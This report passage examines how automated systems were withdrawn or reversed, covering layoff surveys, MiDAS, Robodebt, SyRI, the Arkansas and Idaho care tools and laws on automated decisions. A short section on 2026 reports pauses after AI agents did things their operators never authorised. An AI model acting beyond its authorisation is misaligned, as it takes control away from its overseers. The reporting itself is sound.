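Much of the disagreement comes from different denominators. Robert Half doesn't specify whether its 29 per cent is a share of all employers or only of those that had cut jobs. Suppose that 39 per cent of employers had cut jobs because of AI, as in Orgvue's survey. If 29 per cent of all employers had both cut and restored roles, about 74 per cent of those that cut had restored roles. If 29 per cent is a share of the employers that cut, only about 11 per cent of all employers had restored roles. Neither result is an estimate, because Orgvue surveyed different people, but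 Robert Half's figure could mean that reversal is normal or that it is fairly rare.

Careerminds has the highest figure partly because it surveyed only organisations that had made layoffs in the past year. Its 68 per cent is the share of organisations that had refilled at least a quarter of the roles they cut, not the share of jobs that came back. Of all the organisations surveyed, 32.7 per cent had refilled between a quarter and a half of the roles, and 35.6 per cent had refilled more than half. If the rest refilled less than a quarter, the average organisation restored between 26 and 60 per cent of what it had cut. Orgvue's 55 per cent measures regret, which does not always lead to a reversal.

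Survey results also depend on the question's wording and the choice of respondents. IBTimes UK reports that 20 per cent of service leaders had cut staff because of AI. It also reports a Gartner survey of executives at 350 large organisations, in which about 80 per cent had reduced headcount as part of their AI initiatives. Large organisations may cut more, but a reduction made "as part of" an initiative need not have been caused by AI. Kathy Ross, an analyst at Gartner, attributes most recent cuts at least partly to wider economic conditions.

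Employment records give a much lower figure than any of the opinion surveys. The workplace software company Visier analysed data on 2.4 million employees at 142 companies and found that about 5.3 per cent of laid-off employees returned to their former employer, as reported in Axios's *“Boomerang” hires suggest AI layoffs aren't sticking* (2025). This figure includes layoffs unrelated to AI. It also counts people, whereas Robert Half and Careerminds count roles, and a company can refill a role without rehiring the person who held it. The role counts therefore don't show how many former employees returned, which is needed to judge how much knowledge was retained.

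A restored role also does not necessarily mean that people have taken the work back. In the Canadian survey, the most common reasons for restoring roles, at 38 per cent each, were that AI needed more oversight than expected and that business had grown. Someone hired to check a chatbot's answers is doing a new job and has not replaced the chatbot, and a growing company might have hired anyway. Reversal better fits the answers of the 37 per cent who said the old roles involved relationships that AI could not manage and the 36 per cent who said the roles required institutional knowledge. The eight reasons Canadian HR Reporter lists all fall between 33 and 38 per cent, so there is little basis for ranking them.

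The sponsors' interests are another reason for caution. A staffing firm benefits if employers conclude that they need more people, and an outplacement firm benefits if employers conclude that they handled layoffs badly. These interests could affect which questions the sponsors ask and which results they publicise, even if the answers are true.

### Cases missing from every count

The academic studies don't show how often automation is reversed. In Johnson and colleagues' study, owners abandoned 24 of 40 algorithms, or 60 per cent, but the researchers chose well-documented campaigns from a range of fields and stopped adding cases when new ones no longer revealed new themes. Chappidi and Singh found 91 abandoned systems among 2,109 database entries, or about 4 per cent, but the database lists incidents and controversies, some of which don't involve an AI system at all. Neither total is the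 number of automated systems in use, and both counts of abandoned systems include some that had never taken over any work.

Of the missing cases, unnoticed failures and systems that nobody challenges because they work well would lower the rate if counted, while quiet withdrawals would raise it. Chappidi and Singh's survey suggests that quiet withdrawals are hard to find even by asking, because practitioners were more inclined to describe projects that had continued.

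An invented example shows how much the omissions could mislead. Of 1,000 automated systems in use, 100 attract public criticism, and their owners return the work to people in 60 cases. Owners of the other 900 do the same in 90 cases. A researcher relying on press reports would see only the 100 criticised systems and calculate a reversal rate of 60 per cent, when the true rate is 15 per cent. The researcher would also find public criticism behind every reversal, although 90 of the 150 happened without it. Criticism raises the chance of reversal from 10 to 60 per cent in this example, but the researcher could not discover that without data on the systems nobody criticised.

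The business surveys also have gaps. A company that failed after cutting too many staff is unlikely to answer a questionnaire about rehiring. Surveys of layoffs also miss employers that delegate work to AI without dismissing anyone. Most of the service leaders in Gartner's survey said their headcount had stayed steady while they supported more customers. If AI handles the extra customers, it is doing a growing share of the work, but the employer has no job cuts to regret and no former employees to rehire.

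A better estimate for government would start with a list of every system in use. Most of the public bodies that Redden and colleagues studied do not publish such a register, though Amsterdam, Helsinki and New York do. To measure reversal, a register would have to keep entries for withdrawn systems and record who took over the work.

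## How failures became visible enough to act on

A fault may exist for months before it triggers a system's withdrawal, and counts of withdrawn systems don't explain how it comes to do so. Three American cases have records detailed enough to trace this: Tessa, an eating disorder charity's chatbot; Oregon's tool for screening reports of child abuse; and MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, which accused people of unemployment benefit fraud.

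Whether Tessa and the Oregon tool count as fast withdrawals, and MiDAS as a slow one, depends on the starting date. Counting from launch, Tessa lasted about 15 months, MiDAS's automated fraud decisions 22 months and the Oregon tool about four years. Tessa and the Oregon tool were quick only between a damaging publication and the decision to stop. Michigan was slowest to provide redress. A court approved the main settlement in 2024, more than eight years after the automated decisions stopped.

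### Tessa

Researchers designed the chatbot Tessa to help prevent eating disorders. Michigan Public (2023) reported that AI features added later caused it to give weight-loss advice. Johnson and colleagues record no criticism of Tessa between its release in February 2022 and May 2023, when news broke that the National Eating Disorder Association had dismissed its helpline staff after they decided to unionise, and that it planned to direct callers to the chatbot. Five days later the activist Sharon Maxwell posted screenshots of Tessa advising her on how to lose weight. A vice-president of the charity accused her of lying, then deleted and retracted the comment when other users objected. According to Morris (2023), in *National Eating Disorder Association shuts down A.I. chatbot*, the charity said it learned of the problem on a Monday night, and Tessa was offline by Wednesday.

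The announcement about the helpline gave outsiders a reason to test the chatbot, which they had been able to use without special access for over a year. Gizmodo also tried it and found that it failed to respond to simple prompts such as "I hate my body". A screenshot was strong evidence because nobody needs training to see why a service for people with eating disorders should not tell them to count calories. The quick withdrawal doesn't show that the problem was detected quickly, because without knowing when the charity's chatbot acquired its new features, one can't tell whether it had been giving this advice for days or months.

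Withdrawing the chatbot also did not restore the helpline, which a few employees and many volunteers had run. After the chatbot went offline, Gizmodo reported that the helpline was still due to close on 1 June, so within days callers would have neither service. The withdrawal was not a reversal unless the charity later reopened the helpline.

### Oregon's screening tool

From 2018, workers on Oregon's child abuse hotline saw a numerical risk score when deciding whether to send a social worker to investigate a family. The Oregon Department of Human Services had argued that such a tool could make screening more effective, efficient and equitable. In 2022 it said it was dropping the tool for a similar reason, to reduce disparities between families.

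Oregon's decision came somewhat more than two weeks after an Associated Press story. Willamette Week (2022) dates the story to April and the email telling staff of the decision to 19 May, although Johnson and colleagues give the interval as two weeks. The story was about a different tool, in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which had inspired Oregon's. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University had found that the Pennsylvania tool initially flagged a disproportionate number of Black children for "mandatory" neglect investigations. Oregon had built its own version differently, using only internal child welfare data and adding a "fairness correction". Nobody had publicly shown that the Oregon tool had the same fault.

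Ho and Burke (2022) reported in *Oregon dropping AI tool used to help decide child abuse cases* that Ron Wyden, a senator from Oregon, contacted the department after the story to ask about racial bias. He had raised concerns about its algorithms before. A department spokesman said that officials had long been considering a change but declined to explain why they made it then. The story may therefore have caused the decision, hastened it or merely preceded it.

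Oregon replaced the algorithm with the Structured Decision Making model, a screening process that many other child welfare agencies use. Hotline workers had made the final decision all along, so removing the algorithm's score restored only some of their influence. How much depends on how tightly the new process directs them. Months earlier, the department had also paused a second algorithm, citing inadequate data. That algorithm helped decide when foster children could return to their families.

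### How MiDAS produced accusations

The fullest account of MiDAS is in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, a 2020 ruling in a suit by people whom the system had accused. MiDAS used hand-written rules and went live in October 2013. A typical accusation went through five steps:

1. MiDAS compared the pay that an employer had reported for each quarter with the worker's benefit claims, including claims up to six years old. If the employer had not broken the pay down by week, MiDAS divided it equally over the quarter's 13 weeks.
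2. When pay and benefits seemed to overlap, MiDAS flagged the case and issued a multiple-choice questionnaire.
3. MiDAS recorded intentional fraud if the claimant did not reply within 10 days online or 14 days on paper, or if the claimant chose certain answers. It had no way of judging intent.
4. It sent notices demanding the money back, with a penalty of two to four times the overpayment.
5. If the claimant did not appeal within 30 days, it demanded payment and then intercepted tax refunds. If those did not cover the debt, the agency garnished wages.

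The averaging in step 1, which the District Court calls "income-spreading", could make an honest claim look fraudulent. Suppose a woman earned $6,500 in the first five weeks of a quarter, lost her job and claimed benefits for the other eight. MiDAS would have recorded earnings of $500 for every week, including the eight in which she truthfully reported no pay.

The questionnaires in Step 2 often failed to warn people. In an earlier opinion, the District Court noted that some went to dormant online accounts and that the system failed to send others. Patti Jo Cahoo, the lead plaintiff, did not answer hers, which the agency had posted to an account she rarely checked because she no longer claimed benefits. The agency then demanded $34,475, including $28,380 in penalties.

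According to Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*, some errors arose because a fault in importing data often left the system without information it needed. But the agency, which controlled the system's logic, made the rule that silence meant fraud. Its consultants, CSG, had urged it to change a culture in which staff hesitated to find fraud because they thought the penalties too harsh. They had also advised that an examiner should review each recommended decision. The agency instead let the software decide alone.

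### How many accusations were wrong

The best-known error rate for MiDAS, 93 per cent, comes from a partial review in late 2016. Of 53,633 cases that the system had flagged, the state had re-examined 22,427 and found no fraud in 20,965, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017). The complete review gave a lower rate. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (August 2017) reported on 62,784 cases in which people had not appealed. The agency reversed 85 per cent of the 40,195 findings that the computer had made alone and 44 per cent of the 22,589 in which an investigator had also been involved, for a total of about 44,000, or 70 per cent. The number of people wrongly accused is less certain because one person could have several cases.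 Government Technology put it at 20,000 or more.

The gap between 85 and 44 per cent suggests that human involvement helped, though the computer may have referred different kinds of cases to investigators. A reversal rate of 44 per cent is still very high. One likely reason is that staff who decided fraud cases applied the same rules as the software, so they could make the same mistakes.

A reversed finding did not always mean that the claimant had been entitled to the money. The agency said that in most reversed cases it had overpaid people who had not intended fraud, but its interim figures leave room for doubt. In a batch of 14,454 cases with some staff involvement, it attributed 72 per cent of reversals to income-spreading, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). The U.S.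 Department of Labor had disallowed that practice, and employers often would not supply weekly figures, so the agency had no sound evidence of whether it had overpaid those claimants.

### Who noticed, and when the accusations stopped

People inside the agency noticed the problem early. In a later ruling in the Cahoo case, the District Court described testimony from two senior officials. Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who headed the policy unit, said he had advised against the rules for finding fraud and that his advice "went unheeded". Sharon Moffett-Massey, the director, said she had the automated fraud decisions turned off around August 2015 because staff told her the system was finding fraud too often. Both were defendants with an interest in appearing to have acted responsibly, but their accounts agree that employees recognised a problem.

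People outside the agency also drew attention to the false accusations. Bridge Michigan credits Steve Gray, then an advocate for claimants, with exposing them; the governor later appointed him to run the agency. Detroit Metro Times reported that the Sugar Law Center, a legal group in Detroit, joined a federal lawsuit and received hundreds of calls from people who said the state had wrongly accused them.

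The federal regulator's written objections came after the switch-off. In September 2015 a Labor Department official warned Moffett-Massey that an automated system could not make fraud determinations. She replied that her staff had found no such limit in the regulations, and in November the department formally found a violation. The department had begun its review around 2015, so the prospect of federal criticism may have influenced her decision, but judging by the order of events, her own staff deserve the most direct credit.

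Some critics doubted that automated decisions had ended. In May 2016 a Sugar Law Center lawyer said that the state "continues to auto-adjudicate fraud cases", according to Michigan Public (2016). A year later the agency insisted that only trained staff had made fraud decisions since August 2015. Michigan then passed a law against fraud findings based solely on discrepancies identified by a computer. The reversal was partial, because people took back the fraud decision but the rest of MiDAS kept running. Years later the agency was still preparing to replace the system under a $78 million contract with the consulting firm Deloitte, Bridge Michigan reported.

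### Nine years of lawsuits and refunds

Refunds began before the main lawsuits ended. In the federal suit that the Sugar Law Center had joined, the state agreed to suspend collection on the automated findings and review them. By August 2017 it was refunding $20.8 million. Many people whose findings the state reversed received nothing, often because the agency had never collected the penalty. In the interim batch, the agency owed a refund in only 13 per cent of reversed cases.

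Damages for the seizures took longer. Grant Bauserman's case shows why an individual appeal was not enough. The agency told him in December 2014 that he owed $19,910. He protested on time, but the agency still took his tax refund in June 2015 and did not declare its findings void and return the money until September. He and others sued on behalf of everyone in their position. The state argued that they had sued too late and could not claim damages. In 2019 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that the six-month deadline ran from the first seizure of property, which meant Bauserman had sued in time but another plaintiff had not. In *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the court held, four to three, that people could seek damages for this kind of breach of the state constitution.

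The parties announced a $20 million settlement that October. The State of Michigan (2022) acknowledged that the 2019 ruling had reduced the number of people eligible. According to WXYZ, a Detroit television station, lawyers received 9,989 submissions, and 3,206 people qualified. Those people were to recover all of their calculated losses, which totaled $5.16 million, and split another $3 million equally, or about $936 each, with extra awards for hardship. The Michigan Department of Attorney General (2024) expected payments in the first quarter of 2024.

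Cahoo's federal suit achieved less. The District Court refused to let it proceed as a class action. In a 2023 appeal, *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*, the Sixth Circuit held that Moffett-Massey and Geskey were immune because the four remaining plaintiffs had received notices and a chance to appeal before they lost any money, and no earlier case clearly established that such a procedure was unlawful. Claims against two contractors remained open.

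### Pauses by AI developers in 2026

In 2026, AI developers paused some of their own systems after incidents involving AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. OpenAI, for example, disclosed in July that it had suspended an internal model and later restored it, the kind of temporary pause that does not count as a reversal.

Such incidents can be easier to recognise than the errors in Michigan. When an agent does something its operators never authorised, their logs may contain a dated record of it, whereas a wrong fraud finding looks like a correct one. The developer can also stop its own model without waiting for a court. But because the developer expects to switch the model back on, a pause is a poor test of whether its staff could manage without it.

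### Features of a visible failure

Five features seem to have helped people recognise these failures and press for action. There are too few cases to rank the features, and the Oregon case suggests that not all of them are necessary, since officials there acted after reporters exposed a fault in another state's tool.

Harm to many people is easiest to see when those people can find each other. England's 2020 exam algorithm affected a whole year group on the same day, whereas MiDAS harmed tens of thousands of people through separate accusations over 22 months. Each claimant saw only their own case, but the agency's staff and the Sugar Law Center saw enough cases to recognise a pattern.

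When a change happens on a known date, people can compare conditions before and after it. People in Arkansas could do this when their hours of care fell, and the news about the helpline drew attention to Tessa. A family in Oregon that had never been investigated had no earlier score or decision to compare with a new one. Gradual changes have no single date, so people can miss them as their baseline shifts.

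People also complain differently when they know that a machine made the decision. Tessa's users knew it was a chatbot. But Michigan's fraud notices carried the director's name under the words "authorized by", so even a careful reader had little reason to suspect that software had made the decision, or that thousands of others had received the same notice for the same reason.

Records let critics prove what they suspected. Maxwell had screenshots, and people in Arkansas could point to their previous hours. Claimants in Michigan needed weekly pay figures, sometimes for jobs they had left years earlier. The agency's own files were useful later. An agency witness testified that an examiner had decided the case of Kristen Mendyk, one of the plaintiffs. But the file marked each stage of the decision "batch", meaning an automatic change, and the stages had passed within seconds of each other between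 8 p.m. and 1 a.m.

Finally, a critic needs influence with whoever can stop the system or order a review. Geskey had legal expertise and a senior post but still could not get the rules changed. Maxwell had no authority over the charity, but she could embarrass it in front of the people it served. In Michigan, the governor's office said state law barred it from reviewing cases more than a year old. Congressman Sander Levin had the standing to challenge this, and replied that, according to the Labor Department, the limit did not apply where the state had broken federal rules. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that he called for a review of every automated case in December 2016. The agency had completed one by the following August.

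## What courts and statutes could compel

A critic with no influence over an agency can still sue it, and a judge can order officials to stop using a system even if its failures don't embarrass them. Claimants won lawsuits in Australia, the Netherlands, Arkansas and Idaho, but none of the resulting orders required an institution to give the work back to people.

| System | Who sued | Rule broken | Result | Launch to stop | Who did the work afterwards |
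|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt, Australia | Deanna Amato, then a class of about 648,000 | Averaged income alone could not establish a welfare debt | Consent orders in 2019, then a class settlement | April 2015 to November 2019 | The government refunded the debts and did not recalculate them by hand |
| SyRI, Netherlands | Civil rights groups, a trade union federation and two writers | The right to private life | The court declared the law behind the system not binding | 2014 to February 2020 | Fraud investigators, who had always followed up the system's leads |
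| Home-care formula, Arkansas | Seven people in the programme | Public notice of new rules | A ban until the state adopted the rule properly | January 2016 to May 2018, then back from October to December 2018 | Assessments fell behind, the formula returned, and another tool replaced it |
| Home-care budget tool, Idaho | Sixteen people, for a class of about 4,000 | Due process under the US constitution | A settlement that promised a better tool | Still in use in March 2025 | The old tool, with the earlier budgets as a safeguard |

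### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme looked for overpaid benefits by the same kind of averaging as MiDAS. The Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement* explains that officials spread a person's income from tax records evenly over the fortnights under review, although benefits depended on what the person earned in each fortnight.

In an invented case with simplified benefit rules, a student earns A$1,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then stops work and claims a benefit of $500 a fortnight for the remaining 13 fortnights of the year. The benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above $100 a fortnight. She earns nothing while claiming, so she is entitled to the full $500. Averaging spreads her $13,000 over all 26 fortnights, which makes her appear to have earned $500 in each. On that income, her benefit would have been $300. Officials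 would therefore demand $200 for each of the 13 fortnights she claimed, or $2,600, even though she had reported her earnings correctly.

Deanna Amato, a local government employee, learned of her alleged debt in January 2019, when the government took her entire tax refund of $1,709.87. Centrelink, the benefits agency, had sent its letters to her old address, according to Carney (2019), a legal scholar at the University of Sydney. It was seeking repayment of $2,754 for a student benefit paid in 2012. The Guardian's *Government admits robodebt was unlawful as it settles legal challenge* (2019) gives the debt as $2,500, and a 10 per cent penalty would account for the difference.

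Victoria Legal Aid brought a test case on Amato's behalf. The Canberra Times reported that the government conceded shortly before the hearing. The Federal Court made its orders by consent that November. Centrelink had changed its practice about a week earlier, in an internal email that Carney describes, so the prospect of a judgment seems to have had more effect than the judgment itself. The orders formally covered only Amato's debt, but the government could hardly defend other debts based on the same calculation.

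Earlier defeats had been much easier for the government to contain. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that the first tier of Australia's administrative appeals tribunal had rejected income averaging in numerous cases. The scheme continued anyway. Each decision covered only one person's debt, so the government could obey it and keep averaging everyone else's income. By not appealing, it also avoided a ruling from a higher court. Tech Policy Press' *Automation and the Fight for Care* describes the same problem in American home care, where a person can win an appeal without any change to the algorithm.

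The class action dealt with the debts together. Its settlement required the government to drop invalid debts and pay $112 million in interest, which also had to cover legal costs. That is less than $175 for each of the 648,000 group members, although only some of them qualified. Most of the redress came from refunding the money people had paid. When Justice Bernard Murphy approved the settlement in 2021, he found that the government had unlawfully collected about $751 million from some 381,000 people.

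A public inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, then uncovered evidence that the lawsuits had not. It traced the scheme from a pilot in April 2015 to November 2019, when officials stopped using averaging as the only basis for a debt. The commission could require people to hand over documents, and the government produced more than 958,000 of them, according to Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). These helped to show how officials had set aside doubts about the scheme's legality. The Australian Government accepted all 56 recommendations, some only in principle, and acknowledged that its own checks should have ended the scheme long before the court did. Lawyers for the class used the new evidence to reopen the question of compensation, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further $475 million, subject to the court's approval.

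Robodebt was also unusually easy to stop without a fallback, because the government could give the money back instead of recalculating the debts. Recalculating them properly would have meant collecting payslips or bank records, often years old, for hundreds of thousands of people. A state that allocates home care can't solve the problem with refunds, because disabled people still need someone to decide how many hours they get.

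### SyRI

The Dutch government could also give up its system without finding a replacement first. System Risk Indication (SyRI) combined different public bodies' records on matters such as work, tax, benefits and housing to identify people who might be committing fraud. A flag marked a person as worth investigating but did not cut their benefits. Redden and colleagues date the system from 2014 to 2020.

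The claimants included the Dutch section of the International Commission of Jurists, the trade union federation FNV and the writers Tommy Wieringa and Maxim Februari. They did not have to show that SyRI had wrongly accused a particular person. On 5 February 2020 the District Court of The Hague held that the legislation behind SyRI violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. The judges accepted that the state had good reason to fight fraud and could use new technology to do it. But the government would not disclose the risk model, so neither the court nor the people affected could check how it worked. The court declared the legislation not binding, and the government did not appeal.

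This was a more substantial defeat than a ruling on procedure, because the government could not fix the problem by publishing a notice and passing the same rule again. But the court objected to a system that nobody outside government could examine, so a more transparent successor might have satisfied it. SyRI was easy to replace because it only supplied leads. Investigators still had their jobs and could find cases in other ways, though perhaps fewer cases.

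### Arkansas and the missing method

The first successful lawsuit in Arkansas protected only one person. Ethel Jacobs was 90 and bedridden, with advanced dementia, when the state's new formula cut her care from 46 to 35 hours a week. After a three-day trial in 2016, a federal judge ordered the state to restore her hours until it explained the cut in writing, according to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Federal Judge Orders DHS to Stop Benefit Cuts* (2016). The formula, which had reduced hours for 47 per cent of the people in the programme, stayed in place for everyone else.

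Seven others sued in state court in January 2017, saying the formula had cut their hours by an average of 43 per cent, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017). Within two weeks Judge Griffen barred the state from using the formula to reduce their hours, and the state's Supreme Court upheld that order in November. The first order covered only the seven, but his ruling of May 2018 protected everyone in the programme. The fault he found was in the public notice, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS found in contempt over rule changes*. State law required at least 30 days' notice of a rule change, but the notice for this one had not mentioned the new way of setting hours, and a letter had told participants to expect "the same services".

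The state now had nurses but said it could not lawfully use them. According to the Arkansas Department of Human Services, federal Medicaid officials had approved the programme on the understanding that Arkansas would adopt an objective tool. The federal government paid about 70 per cent of the cost and could withhold the money if the state broke the terms. Kevin De Liban, the Legal Aid lawyer who brought the case, replied that federal regulations did not require an algorithm, the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS told to apply disabled care tool* reported. Griffen agreed and called the state's claim the "latest example" of its defiance, according to the Associated Press. But as a county judge, he could neither make the federal government approve another method nor guarantee that it would keep paying.

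The backlog grew while the argument continued. In June 2018 the state had 870 unprocessed applications and 1,360 participants overdue for their annual assessment. By October, the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported, there were almost 2,400 unprocessed applications and more than 2,800 overdue assessments. The ban had protected people already in the programme from further cuts, but much of the harm it caused fell on applicants, who had no hours to protect.

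Griffen lifted the ban on 8 October, after the state had invited public comments, held five hearings and adopted the rule again. The following April the state's Supreme Court voted five to two to overturn his finding of contempt. The majority held that he had told officials to adopt the rule properly and that they had done so with their emergency rule. Chief Justice Dan Kemp, dissenting, saw no sign that the department had first asked federal officials whether it could use another method.

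The formula lasted less than three months after its return, and pressure from outside the courts seems to have ended it. The claimants' lawyer writes in *Medicaid Home-Based Care* that press coverage led to long-term pressure from legislators, who eventually told the state to drop the formula. Arkansas had to devise a new assessment process, but it did not go back to the nurses' judgement. From January 2019 it used a simpler tool that still relied on algorithms. The lawyer's account of the years after 2018, also titled *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, says that the new tool found 30 per cent of participants ineligible for any care, and many lost their care before they could appeal.

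That led to another lawsuit, this time against individual officials, which settled for almost $500,000. This is probably the $460,000 settlement that three plaintiffs received. If so, it compensated people who lost their care under the replacement, but not those whose hours the original formula had cut.

### Idaho's thirteen years

Idaho's Medicaid programme set an annual budget for each adult with a developmental disability who lived outside an institution. An assessor recorded the person's needs, and a spreadsheet converted them into a dollar amount. In 2011 and 2012 some budgets fell sharply. One man's dropped from $52,000 to $34,000, one of the claimants' lawyers told the US Senate in *Testimony of Ritchie Eppink* (Eppink, 2023). Asked how the state had calculated the cuts, its attorneys replied that the method was a trade secret. The claimants obtained the formulas only through a lawsuit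 filed in January 2012.

In 2016 Judge Winmill ruled in *K.W. ex rel. D.W. v. Armstrong* that Idaho's tool for setting Medicaid budgets was so unreliable that it arbitrarily deprived people of their benefits, in breach of due process. The state had built the tool from poor data, starting with 3,512 records, of which its statistical software could use only 733. Officials themselves estimated that the tool would give 10 to 15 per cent of people too little. Staff had once reconsidered disputed budgets by hand and raised 62 per cent of those they reviewed, but the state had abolished that process.

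The judge directed Idaho officials to work with the claimants' lawyers on a plan to improve the tool and test it regularly, but did not order the state to stop using it. In the terms used for the other cases, this was a repair. The claimants got much stronger redress than those in Arkansas because an injunction had already restored earlier budgets. The injunction was worth about $30 million a year to a class of about 4,000 people, according to the ACLU's *Federal Court Rules Against Idaho Department of Health and Welfare*.

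Idaho never produced the new tool that it aimed to have within two years under a settlement the court approved in January 2017. Meanwhile, people could keep their earlier budget if it was higher. The state missed the two-year goal and then a court deadline of June 2022. The US District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2025) describes two main obstacles. First, federal officials wanted the old and new assessments to run side by side for a time, and the state decided on its own to wait until that requirement expired. Then the publisher of the new assessment refused to let claimants see its manual. When the court ruled for the claimants, the publisher would no longer work with Idaho, and the state had to restart its search for a tool.

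By March 2025 the old tool was still in use, and Winmill held the state in contempt. The claimants asked him for something close to a reversal until a new tool was ready. Each person's budget would equal the cost of the services that officials approved in their annual plan, and only those who wanted a calculated budget would get one. Winmill refused. The state had argued that the change would need approval from the legislature and federal officials, could lead to waiting lists, and would take as many hours of work as introducing a new tool. He concluded that the change would only delay a lasting solution.

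Winmill had by then overseen the case for 13 years. He wrote that federal courts "aren't at their best" when supervising settlements meant to reform whole departments of a state agency. He had already appointed a special master, an outside expert who helps the parties carry out a settlement and reports to the judge. Idaho's Medicaid officials were still giving participants updates about an assessment tool in September 2025, according to the ACLU of Idaho's *Medicaid holds online update on assessment tool*.

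Eppink told the Senate that reaching the settlement took more than 2,000 hours of work by lawyers and paralegals, and over $40,000 for three experts who could make sense of the formulas. The state eventually paid much of the claimants' bill. Winmill awarded them $400,234 in fees in 2016 and another $115,380 after the dispute over the deadline. Such awards come years after the work, so somebody has to finance the case until then. Eppink called it a lucky coincidence that the families had reached him when he had time to help. Other people with equally good claims may never have found a lawyer, which is one reason the number of successful lawsuits is a poor guide to the number of unlawful systems.

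### What a judge cannot order into existence

A court can void a decision, forbid a method or set a deadline, but it cannot supply trained assessors. If an agency no longer employs any, an order to stop may leave the work undone. Johnson and colleagues say that officials had to improvise after such rulings, which fairly describes Arkansas. But a lack of staff alone did not hold up either home-care case. Arkansas still employed nurses, and Idaho's contractor said it could find the staff to run both assessments at once. The officials lacked a method that the law, the federal government and the claimants would all accept, and a judge cannot produce that alone either.

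Courts and statutes were therefore most effective at providing redress and stopping automated systems. They worked best where the remedy was money, as in Australia and in Michigan's MiDAS litigation, because a government can pay a refund without knowing how to do the work manually again. The judges in both home-care cases had a harder choice, because a quick ban could halt assessments, while a long transition could leave a faulty tool in use for years.

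### What the current rules attach to

Claimants in the European Union can rely on a specific rule instead of general principles such as due process. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An institution may still make such a decision if a contract requires it, if the person has explicitly consented, or if a law authorises it and protects the person's interests. In the first two cases, the person can demand human intervention and contest the result.

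Under the last exception, Arkansas could probably have kept using its formula if it had properly adopted a rule that authorised the formula and included suitable safeguards. Article 22 may also become weaker. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed wording that would let a company treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it.

Britain has already loosened its version of the restriction on solely automated decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the general restriction with permission to automate significant decisions if people can learn about the decision, respond to it, contest it and obtain human intervention. The new rules took effect in February 2026. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health information. The act defines a solely automated decision as one with no "meaningful human involvement", so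 a person's mere presence does not exempt a decision from the rules.

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems before they make decisions. It classes welfare eligibility, hiring and credit scoring as high-risk uses, which means that people with suitable training and authority must oversee the system and be able to override its output or stop it. Those duties would have applied from August 2026, but a law that entered into force in July 2026 moved them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). An agency that installs a high-risk system in the meantime may already depend on it when the oversight duties begin.

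California's 2026 law on dismissals is narrower and concerns dismissals that AI alone decides. As with Article 22, whether it applies depends on the part software played in a particular decision. None of these provisions depends on how much of an institution's work software does, or on whether the institution could still function without it. An employer could automate almost everything that leads up to a dismissal and still comply with such a rule, as long as a person contributed enough at the end. Rules that require an institution to maintain a fallback mostly come from other areas of law.

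### Whether a signature is enough

If a law restricts only decisions that software makes alone, an institution can have an employee sign each one. Signing takes a few seconds, the software still makes the decisions, and the law no longer seems to apply.

In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A woman in Germany had been refused a loan after SCHUFA, a credit information agency, gave the bank a poor score for her. She asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score. SCHUFA would explain only in outline, and argued that it merely provided information and the bank made the decision. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to a refusal in almost every instance. The European judges reasoned that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision,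 the woman would have no protection, because SCHUFA could say it had decided nothing and the bank could not explain a calculation it had never seen.

By the same reasoning, the nurses' visits in Arkansas would not have exempted the state's formula from the rule. Similarly, under guidelines from Europe's data protection authorities, an institution cannot escape Article 22 by inventing human involvement, and an employee who reviews a decision must have the authority and competence to change it. A purely nominal signature therefore does not count as human involvement under European law, and it should not count under the British definition either.

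Cases between a rubber stamp and a real decision are much harder to judge. Oregon's hotline workers saw a risk score but decided whether to send an investigator themselves, and a court would need evidence of how heavily they relied on the score. The SCHUFA judgment gives no percentage at which reliance becomes strong. A rate of agreement would not settle the matter either, because staff who accept 98 per cent of a system's recommendations may be careless or may be working with a very good system. Cases in which the system was plainly wrong are more informative. Idaho's reviewers raised most of the budgets they looked at, so their involvement made a difference. Michigan's fraud investigators, by contrast, may have satisfied any legal test of human involvement and still repeated the software's mistakes.

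## Staff who still knew the work

When a court stopped the Arkansas formula, the state still employed nurses but had no approved way for them to set hours. Texas and Ford were free to give work back to people, but they had fewer staff who knew the work. Texas reversed course while hundreds of its welfare workers were leaving, and Ford did so after many of its veteran engineers had left. Commonwealth Bank of Australia reversed course while its experienced staff still worked there.

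### Commonwealth Bank's 45 jobs

In July 2025 Commonwealth Bank told the Finance Sector Union that it would cut 90 jobs. It planned to replace the people in 45 of those jobs, all on its customer enquiry line, with a new AI voice bot, according to American Banker's *Australia's CBA halts AI-driven layoffs amid union pressure*. The bank claimed that the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week, according to Digital Watch's *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts after union pressure*.

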